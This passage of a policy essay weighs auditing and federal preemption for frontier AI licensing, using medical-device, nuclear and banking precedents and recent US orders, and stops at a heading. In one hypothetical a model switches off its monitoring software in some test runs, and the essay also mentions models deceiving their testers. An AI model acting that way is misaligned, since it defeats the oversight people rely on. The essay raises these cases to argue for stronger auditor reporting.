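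The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to audit its quality system. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany two years earlier, had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued the certifier for €40,000, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017).

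Schmitt argued that TÜV Rheinland could have exposed the fraud by reading PIP's business records, testing the implants and inspecting without notice. Courts disagreed about whether patients could recover damages from a certifier. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that in 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it. German courts had rejected such claims.

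Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred Schmitt's case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in 2017 that the rules then in force gave a notified body no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. The notified body had to act, however, if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The EU court also held that a notified body's role is to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could sue one that failed (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

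Such a duty is weak because a certifier who never looks for evidence may never find any. Suppose an implant maker's written procedures call for medical silicone, but its purchase ledger shows large orders of industrial silicone. An auditor could discover the fraud in an afternoon by asking for the ledger. But an auditor who reads the procedures and visits on an agreed date would probably find everything in order and so have no reason to ask for the ledger.

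An AI auditor could make the same mistake by confirming that a developer has a rule about which model version to test, but never opening the test logs. The FRONTIER Act gives its compliance auditors a right to such records, but that right doesn't oblige them to look. Legislators could require auditors to check a random sample of records in every audit, even when nothing seems wrong.

### Stricter certifiers and longer queues

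The EU tightened its rules in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took full effect in 2021. Certifiers must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. Every certifier also had to apply for designation again, and experts from the European Commission and other member states joined the national authority in assessing it. These joint assessments make it harder for one lenient government to approve a weak certifier for the whole EU market.

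Fewer bodies qualified at first than had worked under the old rules, and manufacturers faced long waits for certificates. Many old certificates were due to expire before the qualified bodies could replace them. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. Stricter designation was only one cause of the delays, because the regulation also required more clinical evidence and moved some devices into higher risk classes, so each certificate took more work.

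The EU could extend its deadlines because the devices were already on sale and patients needed them. An AI licensing authority could similarly let developers keep running existing models while they waited for an auditor, which would be reasonable for a model with a long record of safe use. A new frontier model has no such record, so if there were too few auditors, officials would have to delay its release or waive the audit. Licensing auditors a year or two before developers must hire them would help, provided somebody paid the auditors in the meantime.

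### When outside review is optional

The United States uses private reviewers for medical devices much more sparingly. Manufacturers of many lower-risk devices can seek FDA clearance by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Since the late 1990s they have been able to hire an accredited outside firm to review the application first. The firm sends the FDA a recommendation, and the agency makes the decision.

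Few manufacturers have used this option. The FDA would review the application anyway, and for years it often repeated much of the outside firm's work. A manufacturer that paid for a private review could therefore wait for two reviews. The agency has since tried to stop routine repetition, but a private reviewer still has to be noticeably faster or cheaper than the agency to win business.

This partly supports the critics' claim that central approval can reduce demand for private checks. The programme was meant to save the FDA work, but its reviewers would have had no applications to review if companies hadn't needed central approval. In the EU, where only a notified body can issue the compulsory certificate, certifiers have more work than they can handle. The amount of private checking depends more on whether a company needs a private report to get a licence than on whether a licence exists.

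If an AI licensing authority repeated every audit in full before deciding, developers would likewise see the private audit as paying twice for the same answer. Rechecking a random part of each audit instead would avoid most of that duplication.

### Nuclear inspectors from rival companies

In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Plants already needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could order them to shut down. INPO added a second set of inspections. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, watch operators at work, report their criticisms to the plant's owner and rate the plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest.

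The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). As the title suggests, companies accepted such scrutiny from their peers because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every nuclear plant in the country. Each owner therefore had a strong interest in the worst operator's performance. Most owners were also regional utilities that did not compete for the same customers, so they lost little by teaching one another.

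INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but this peer pressure had little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then pressed the directors of the company that owned the plant to deal with its management, and the company's top executives left.

Rees treats the regulator's power as an important part of INPO's influence, and the Peach Bottom case supports this view. The private inspectors had identified bad management but could not make the owner fix it. Their criticism became much harder to ignore once the plant was idle and the owner needed the NRC's permission to restart it. But one case doesn't show how often this happened. Peer pressure may have worked quietly at many other plants, and outsiders would have had no way to know.

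INPO gave the industry a demanding private inspector, but the public gained little additional information because INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential. Confidentiality encourages operators to admit mistakes that they might hide from a newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer. It also meant that people living near Peach Bottom could not read INPO's criticism of the plant's managers, and neither could a journalist who wanted to ask why nothing had changed. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

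Frontier AI developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate, since a disaster caused by one AI system could lead the government to halt work at every laboratory. But AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and a rival's inspector might learn valuable secrets or welcome an excuse to delay a launch. An AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent staff. Peach Bottom's owner had years to fix its faults, so the AI version would probably also need a rule that sends unresolved criticism to the regulator after a fixed time. For instance, if a laboratory left a serious fault unrepaired for 60 days, the regulator would receive the finding and the company's reply.

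### What an AI authority could safely delegate

The FAA's original principle of delegating familiar work and keeping the novel parts is sensible, but it leaves less to delegate in frontier AI. Checking whether a company followed its release procedure and testing its computer security against an established standard are fairly familiar work, but judging whether a new model could deceive its testers is not. An authority without the staff to judge this would be tempted to delegate it anyway, as the FAA did with the safety documents for MCAS.

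Delegation should also lapse when the facts it was based on change, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. Suppose an auditor approves the safeguards of a model that cannot reach the internet, and the developer later connects it and lets it work unsupervised for days. The developer may describe this as an update to an existing product, as Boeing described MCAS as an addition to an existing system. A rule could return the approval decision to the licensing authority whenever a developer gives a model new powers of this kind, whatever the developer calls the change.

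Auditors would need a duty to report worrying results as well as violations. For example, a model might switch off its monitoring software in 1 of 40 test runs, when the developer's framework forbids release only if the rate exceeds 5%. The model passes at 2.5%, but an official deciding whether to approve it would want to know. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's managers could not filter an IVO's reports as Boeing's managers filtered its delegates' concerns. But an IVO would still rely partly on the developer's own test staff, who would be in much the same position as Boeing's delegates. Those staff would need a way to reach officials directly, and protection if they used it.

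Overseeing auditors should be easier to staff in AI than in aviation. If an AI authority had as many engineers as the FAA's Boeing office and licensed three auditors, it could assign eight engineers to each. But those engineers would lose their skill if they only read other people's reports. The FAA could take back the job of issuing Boeing's final certificates because it still employed inspectors who knew how to do it. An AI authority could keep that ability by carrying out some assessments itself, say one in four, chosen at random, in place of the developer's usual auditor. It would then have people ready to take over from an auditor that failed, and developers could not count on it being too short-staffed to remove one.

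## Whether a national licence should displace state oversight

An American state can oversee a company by making rules for it, supervising it through licences and inspections, or suing it. A federal licensing law could leave the states some of these powers and remove others, for example by letting them sue under a federal standard that they cannot change. People debating preemption often overlook this choice, but the history of banking, medicine and nuclear energy suggests that some of these powers are worth much more than others.

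### One rulebook for a national industry

The first argument for preemption is the cost of complying with different state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a Washington panel on 1 December that companies already face contradictory online safety laws. Keith reports that his example was rules that require a service to verify its users' ages but restrict the personal data it can collect to do so. Schruers also worries that states will define AI products differently, and that some services will leave states where compliance is too hard. Carrier Management (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have also called for national standards.

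CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that by 2035 preemption would save the federal government about $39 billion through cheaper contractors and bring in $561 billion in extra tax as AI made the economy grow faster. To get the tax figure, CCIA takes a forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and credits the whole gain to preemption. This assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws stayed in place. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the gain, the extra tax would be about $56 billion. CCIA gives no evidence for the true share.

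CCIA also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but few such laws concern the development of models. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, looked at the 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Most dealt with a narrow use, such as fake sexual images or political advertising, or only set up study groups and research programmes. Only Colorado put extensive duties on developers.

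Fu and Phillips-Robins make a better argument for national rules. Frontier models are expensive to develop but cheap to serve to each additional customer, so developers sell the same model everywhere. A state that burdens such a model imposes costs on the whole country and has little reason to consider them. The federal government can also gather scarce experts in one place, and it already has the national security staff needed to assess risks such as biological weapons. They therefore find the case for federal rules strongest in model development. They also warn that preemption may not speed up innovation, because a single regulator can become a bottleneck.

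The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) would forbid states to regulate AI development. It describes development as inherently interstate, with implications for foreign policy and national security. States also could not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. They would keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting consumers and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

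The same framework asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. It would therefore remove state rules on development without creating a licensing authority to replace them. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that Congress has rarely done this with earlier technologies. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. A licensing law would easily meet that requirement, so its supporters have a stronger case for displacing state law than the White House does.

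### Speed, experiment and a second enforcer

Defenders of state power say that Congress is too slow. In November 2025, attorneys general from both parties, led by those of New York, North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire, warned that sweeping preemption could stop states from responding quickly to new risks, as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports. That July, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

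States can also make mistakes quickly, but they can repeal a bad law without waiting for Congress. A bad national licence might last for decades. Colorado passed its broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Supporters of preemption see this as evidence that states should leave AI alone.

Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy". Utah's lawmakers, for example, are considering whether to require AI audits and how to handle the conflict of interest when a company picks and pays its auditor. Schruers replied that lawmakers first need to define what an audit measures, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. If Utah let companies choose their auditors and another state assigned them, researchers could compare the reports.

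Testing different rules in different states would work better for companies that use AI than for frontier developers. Each state has its own hospitals and employers to compare, but the same five or so developers would be subject to every state's rules. A developer is also unlikely to train a separate model for a single state such as Utah, so it might apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, and the experiment would end with one rule for the country.

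Recent lawsuits support the argument for a second enforcer. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection law. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. The states allege that OpenAI marketed its products as safe while it rushed safety testing and allowed harm to minors. Arizona also alleges that the company failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers. The states are seeking penalties, the deletion of data, and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI meets certain conditions.

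No court has ruled on these claims, but the suits show that a state can use a general law that never mentions frontier AI to challenge a frontier developer's testing practices. The attorneys general filed separately so that local juries would hear the cases. Eight courts could therefore give OpenAI different instructions about the same testing programme, which is what the industry fears.

State enforcement matters most when the federal government is unwilling to act. *State Attorneys General Can Enforce Federal Laws the Executive Branch Won’t* (Noll, 2026) describes attorneys general using antitrust law for this purpose. On AI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly did act, sending OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on the day of the eight lawsuits. But a president who favours the industry can change a federal agency's priorities, and has no such authority over state attorneys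 general.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has fought each attempt at preemption, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. He thinks such a federal law could serve as a common standard.

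### An executive order in place of a statute

While Congress argued, President Trump tried to restrain the states himself. Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the text of Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. The order uses lawsuits, money and existing agencies:

| Who acts | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws |
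| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws, and deny those states some federal broadband money |
| Other agencies | Consider making grants depend on a state not passing or enforcing such laws |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national reporting standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws |
| FTC | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs |

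The communications commission's task matters most for outside scrutiny of frontier developers, because the main state laws on these developers require disclosure. A weak federal standard could displace those laws without adding any checks.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts such orders with airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act, where Congress displaced state rules. The task force, which the Justice Department created in January, has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal rules. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the task force plans to argue, among other things, that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

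Its first major target was Colorado. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law violated free speech and regulated conduct outside Colorado. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, arguing instead that the law compelled and authorised discrimination by race and sex.

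Colorado rewrote the law before the court could rule. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC complained that the new version, which relies on notices to consumers, removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may not fully explain the change, because Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law and called a special session to consider amendments well before anyone sued.

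The second case went better for the state. Minnesota banned AI tools that turn pictures of real people into sexual images, and xAI sued days before the ban took effect. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported xAI. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law. According to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*, the judge found that the public interest strongly favoured the state. But the decision reveals little about preemption, because AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only a free speech claim and the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

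The FTC has sought comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's original one if the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. In October the Justice Department merged its January task force into a larger one. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the new group coordinates the department's civil litigation on advanced AI and will advise on legislation.

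### One standard with many enforcers

Congress could set the standard and have states help enforce it, a compromise between full preemption and full state power. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan calls this "cooperative federalism" and says it would prevent the federal government from being a single point of failure. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, has accepted a version of this compromise, writing in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* that federal law could appropriately preempt state regulation if it were robust and let state attorneys general enforce it.

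Food labelling is a precedent. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that manufacturers in the late 1980s feared having to follow differing state labelling laws and asked Congress for a national one. Congress wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change. It treated vehicle emissions differently. California had rules before the federal government did, so in 1967 Congress let the state seek permission to keep its own and overrode those of other states. Carmakers found two standards manageable.

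The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026) describes a September letter in which a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked for federal regulation, full power to enforce it, and no preemption of state AI laws. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, told industry that he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* quotes similar objections from two AI safety groups to the June draft of the Great American AI Act.

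Their worry is reasonable, because having fifty states enforce a weak federal standard does not make the standard stronger. If the standard requires a developer to hire an auditor but does not require the auditor to examine the model's safeguards, no state attorney general can sue because the auditor ignored them. The value of the compromise depends on what happens when a federal regulator gets the standard wrong, and American banking offers a well-studied example.

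### How a bank regulator displaced state law

An American bank can choose to be licensed under a national charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, or a state charter from a state banking department, and it can switch between the two. State-chartered banks usually also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

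Beginning with North Carolina in 1999, many states passed laws against predatory mortgages, loans on terms likely to trap or ruin the borrower. The laws typically limited fees and penalties for early repayment. In January 2004 the OCC issued a rule exempting national banks from state laws that interfered with their lending. The rule substituted a federal standard that barred national banks from lending mainly on the basis of what they could recover through foreclosure, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. This standard was vaguer than the strictest state laws and left more to the regulator's judgement.

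Two Supreme Court decisions and an act of Congress then redrew the boundary:

| Year | Decision | Effect on the states |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | OCC rule | Could no longer apply many of their lending laws to national banks |
| 2007 | *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* | Could not license or inspect mortgage companies owned by national banks |
| 2009 | *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* | Could sue national banks in court under state laws that still applied to them |
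| 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | Regained authority over those mortgage companies; overriding state consumer laws became harder |

In *Watters*, Michigan wanted to keep supervising a mortgage company after a national bank had taken it over. The Court held that the company shared its parent's protection from state licensing and inspection, although it was not a bank. A frontier developer could similarly put a risky product in a subsidiary and claim that the parent's federal licence covered it. Congress could prevent this by stating in the licensing law which companies and activities the licence protects.

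*Cuomo* began when New York's attorney general asked several national banks for lending records to find out whether they had discriminated by race. The OCC argued that under federal law only it could make such inquiries. The Court distinguished supervising a bank from suing it. It held that a state could not inspect a national bank's books at will or demand records on its own authority, but could file a lawsuit and obtain evidence under a judge's control.

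This meant New York had to bring a plausible lawsuit before it could see the records that might show whether the suit was justified. An attorney general who suspected that an AI developer had skipped its safety tests would have the same problem. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have let attorneys general opt in to receive non-public information from audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. That would give them evidence to start from, and auditing and state enforcement would then strengthen each other.

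Charters also affect the regulator's incentives. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks in the US, is funded mainly by fees from the banks it supervises, and exemption from state law made its charter more attractive. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC moved their main American banks to national charters in 2004. They may have had other reasons, but each large conversion increased the agency's income. A single national AI authority would not compete with other regulators for licensees, but if their fees funded it, it would still have a reason to keep them happy.

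### What happened to the mortgages

The OCC rule created a natural experiment by freeing some lenders from state laws that still bound their competitors. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012) compared national banks' mortgages with those of lenders still subject to the state laws, before and after the rule, in states with and without strong laws.

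An invented example shows why these comparisons are necessary. Suppose that after the rule, in states with strong laws, the default rate on new loans rises by 6 percentage points for national banks and 4 points for other lenders. The 2-point gap could be due to preemption, or national banks might have become more reckless everywhere. Suppose also that in states with no strong law to displace, the default rate rises by half a point more for national banks than for other lenders. That half point has some other cause, so subtracting it from the 2-point gap leaves 1.5 points as the estimated effect of preemption.

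The study found that loans from the exempted banks became more likely to default where preemption had displaced strong state laws, though the effect varied by mortgage type. This is fairly direct evidence that the state rules had restrained risky lending and that the federal rules that replaced them did less to restrain it.

Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2019), in *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, studied the types of loans banks offered rather than defaults. After the rule, national banks made more loans with penalties for early repayment, one of the terms that state laws had limited. In counties where national banks had a large market share, lenders outside the OCC's control also began to offer more loans that put off repayment of the principal. They apparently took more risk to compete with banks that no longer had to follow the same rules.

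*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017), a related paper by Di Maggio and Kermani, two of the same economists, estimates that preemption raised annual lending by 11% between 2004 and 2006. House prices and employment rose with it, and then all three fell sharply. The 11% increase indicates that removing state rules changed behaviour enough to matter to local economies. It does not measure harm, because some of the additional borrowers presumably benefited from their loans.

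These studies are a limited guide to AI. Banks did not receive exemptions at random, and a national housing boom was under way. Much of the worst lending also came from mortgage companies that had no national charter and answered mainly to the states. Above all, the studies compare strong state rules with a weak federal standard, so they cannot show that state rules would have added anything to a strict one.

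The spread of risk to other lenders is relevant to the design of an AI licence. If federally licensed developers no longer had to complete a three-month outside audit that a state still required of smaller companies, the smaller companies would be at a disadvantage. They would press for the same exemption or look for risks they could take that the state rule did not cover. Exempting some companies could therefore weaken scrutiny of companies that were not exempt.

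### Tougher examiners from Washington

Even if state rules did good, states may not be good supervisors. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied state-chartered banks, which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting. The law sets the rotation, usually every 12 or 18 months, so neither the bank nor the regulator chooses who inspects next. The researchers could therefore compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank under the same rules.

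Federal examiners were systematically tougher than state examiners and downgraded banks almost twice as often. State examiners partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when a federal examiner was in charge. Where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government assistance.

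This design is stronger than that of the mortgage studies, because a fixed rotation leaves much less room for other explanations. Its result does not contradict theirs, because they tested state laws and Agarwal and colleagues tested state inspectors. The tough federal examiners worked for the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. Their toughness does not guarantee that other federal regulators are tough, including the OCC, which had exempted national banks from state law.

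Agarwal and colleagues attributed the states' leniency partly to examiners giving more weight to local economic conditions and partly to a shortage of resources. They found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped banks would hire them.

Local interests could push states in opposite directions on AI. California collects taxes from several frontier developers, and many of its voters work for them, so a Californian supervisor might hesitate to delay a release. A state with no AI laboratory would lose little from a delay, so it might inspect more strictly, or it might demand tests that did the rest of the country more harm than good.

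A regulator could also copy the rotation. If a federal team and a state team took turns assessing each developer, a consistent gap between their findings would show that one of them was too lenient or too strict. With only five developers, the gap would take years to measure, and few states could staff a team.

State lawsuits have a better record against large national banks. In 2012, 49 state attorneys general and the federal government reached a settlement of about $25 billion with the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and carry out foreclosures. The servicers' employees had signed thousands of foreclosure documents without checking them. Under the settlement, Joseph Smith, a former North Carolina banking commissioner, became the independent monitor and hired outside firms to test whether the companies kept their promises. The lawsuits led to a large audit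 programme, but only after many people had lost their homes.

### When federal approval ends a lawsuit

American law treats medical devices and drugs differently, although the FDA approves both. Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a balloon catheter burst during heart surgery. He and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected the suit because the FDA had approved the catheter through its full review, and a 1976 statute bars states from adding to the federal requirements for approved devices. A jury verdict that the design was unsafe would have counted as an added requirement.

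The Court had earlier let similar suits proceed when a device had passed only the lighter review for products that resemble older ones. In *Riegel*, it noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review and about 20 on the lighter one. A company therefore gains legal protection only after close examination, which is sensible, but the protection applies even if the examiners missed the fault that later hurt somebody.

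Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost much of her right arm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against the injection method the clinic used. Although the FDA had approved the label, the Supreme Court upheld her award in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Congress had written no preemption clause for prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have obeyed both state and federal law because it could have strengthened the warning without first asking the FDA.

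The Court observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits could reveal unknown dangers. It also gave no weight to a statement in which the FDA claimed that its approval overrode such suits, because the agency had reversed its long-held position without first letting the states and the public comment. The FTC may meet similar resistance if it tries to preempt state AI laws through a policy statement.

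Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court blocked similar suits against makers of generic drugs. A generic's label must match the brand-name drug's label, so its maker could not have added a warning on its own. A patient's right to sue therefore depended on whether the pharmacist had supplied the brand-name drug or the generic.

Congress could accidentally create the same oddity in AI. Suppose a licensed developer needs approval for every change to a chatbot's safeguards, and a user is harmed because a filter was too weak. The developer could argue that federal law prevented it from tightening the filter, and the suit might fail. If the licence let the developer strengthen safeguards at once and notify the authority afterwards, it would lose that defence. The rule on updates would thus decide whether injured users could sue, even if legislators had intended it only as an administrative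 procedure.

These decisions settle who may sue, but not whether lawsuits make products safer. Fear of juries can lead companies to put so many warnings on labels that nobody reads them. But lawsuits reliably produce information. *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (Ross, Hill and colleagues, 2008) used documents from litigation over the painkiller Vioxx and found that employees of its maker, Merck, had drafted studies published under academics' names. The FDA's approval process had not revealed this to doctors.

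A lawsuit against an AI developer could similarly bring out test logs or staff warnings that an auditor with black-box access would never see. *Riegel* also allows a narrower kind of claim, in which patients sue under state law because the company broke federal requirements. The same rule for AI would let a victim argue that a developer had lied to its licensing authority or ignored a licence condition, but not that the authority had made the condition too weak.

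### States that issue nuclear licences

Since 1959, federal nuclear law has let a state take over the licensing of many radioactive materials, such as those that hospitals use to treat cancer and builders use to inspect welds, by signing an agreement with the federal government. Kentucky became the first of these Agreement States in 1962. About 40 states now take part, and they oversee most of the country's licences for such materials.

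To take over, a state must show that its programme protects public health adequately and is compatible with the federal one. Its rules must essentially match the national rules on basic matters such as radiation dose limits, but can be stricter on others. Once the agreement is in force, the state reviews applications, issues licences, inspects users and punishes violations. A hospital in Kentucky, for example, applies to the state for permission and needs no further federal approval.

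The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews each programme every few years, with a team that includes staff from other Agreement States. The team checks whether the state has enough trained people, whether its inspections are thorough and on time, and how it handles accidents. If the programme is failing, the NRC can increase its oversight or take the authority back. These reviews address the leniency that Agarwal and colleagues found in banking, because people from outside the state look for it.

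Reactors are different because the NRC licenses every commercial nuclear power plant itself and keeps control over radiological safety. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court considered California's ban on new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Court held that the federal government alone regulates radiological safety, but it upheld the ban because it accepted California's explanation that uncertainty about waste could make nuclear power too expensive.

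The ruling makes a law's validity depend partly on its purpose, so legislators have an incentive to describe safety concerns as economic ones. States could use the same tactic with AI. The White House framework would stop states from regulating AI development but preserve their zoning powers over AI infrastructure. A state that feared a new model could refuse planning permission for the data centre and cite only its noise and electricity bills.

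In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent radiation victims from suing for punitive damages. Karen Silkwood had worked at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel, and plutonium had contaminated her and her home. After her death, a jury ordered the company to pay $10 million in punitive damages. The ruling meant that a jury could punish the operator for carelessness even though Oklahoma could not set safety rules for the plant.

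Agreement States make sense because thousands of hospitals, laboratories and building firms use radioactive materials, and local inspectors can reach them easily. Frontier development involves about five companies, so splitting their supervision among 40 states would waste scarce experts. In this respect the developers resemble reactors, and businesses that put AI to risky uses resemble the hospitals. A federal authority could license the models and let qualified states approve systems built on them, such as those for medicine or policing. States could then create steady work for auditors who specialise in one use, without duplicating the federal tests of the model.

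### Which powers to leave to the states

The three sectors give different reasons for keeping each power, and the evidence is uneven:

| | Making rules | Supervising | Suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Risky lending grew after preemption displaced strong state laws | State examiners were more lenient than federal ones | Helped produce a large settlement and an independent monitor |
| Medical products | Federal law bars extra requirements for fully approved devices | The FDA reviews new products | Survives for branded drugs; mostly barred for fully approved devices |
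| Nuclear | Federal government alone regulates reactors' radiological safety | States license many users of materials, under federal review | Survived even where states could not set safety rules |

Of the states' existing powers, the power to sue has the strongest case for being kept under a national AI licence. It requires few specialist staff until something has gone wrong, it works when federal officials are unwilling to act, and it can expose records that a developer would otherwise keep private. Congress could reduce the risk of contradictory court orders by letting only a federal court halt a model's development, while leaving states free to seek penalties and damages. *Riegel* also shows why Congress should state in the licensing statute that approval is no defence.

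Whether states should keep their own rules is harder to decide. The mortgage studies support keeping state rules when the federal standard is new, vague or weak, and any first standard for frontier AI will probably be all three. State rules matter particularly for third-party auditing, because a state attorney general who can sue only under federal law cannot require an audit that Congress left out. But if five states each required a different audit of the same model, those audits would occupy most of the people able to do them. Congress could follow the Clean Air Act and allow one alternative to the federal standard, which any state could adopt. A developer would then face at most two sets of audit requirements, and the federal authority could compare its own with the alternative.

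Of the possible state roles, supervising frontier developers has the weakest case. It would require experts whom states do not have, and the best evidence from banking indicates that state examiners are more lenient than federal ones. States can do more good by checking how local employers, hospitals and police forces use AI, provided they assign staff to the work, which New York City largely failed to do for its audit law. They might still want a few people who can interpret a frontier audit, because without them an attorney general could receive a report full of warnings and not recognise grounds for a case.

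## Central approval of AI in practice in the United States, China and the European Union

Three governments already exercise some central control over advanced AI. China requires companies to complete an official filing before offering a generative AI service to the public. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model after its release. The United States has no statutory licence for AI models, but in June 2026 the government took one frontier model offline and held back another.

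### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft he had rejected on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), covers models that are unusually good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests. Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

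Outside auditors have no part in this testing, though officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". State and local authorities are involved only as users and have no say in whether a model is safe to release. Federal officials are to help them obtain security tools, including frontier models in some cases. A city could use such a model to find security flaws in its water utility's software.

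The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that they had finished. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

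The government has a good reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could train their models on published ones. But it could publish who decides, how long a review lasts and how a developer can object without revealing the questions. Without even a list of the risks that officials test for, an outside auditor cannot focus on the risks they leave out.

### How the government suspended Fable 5

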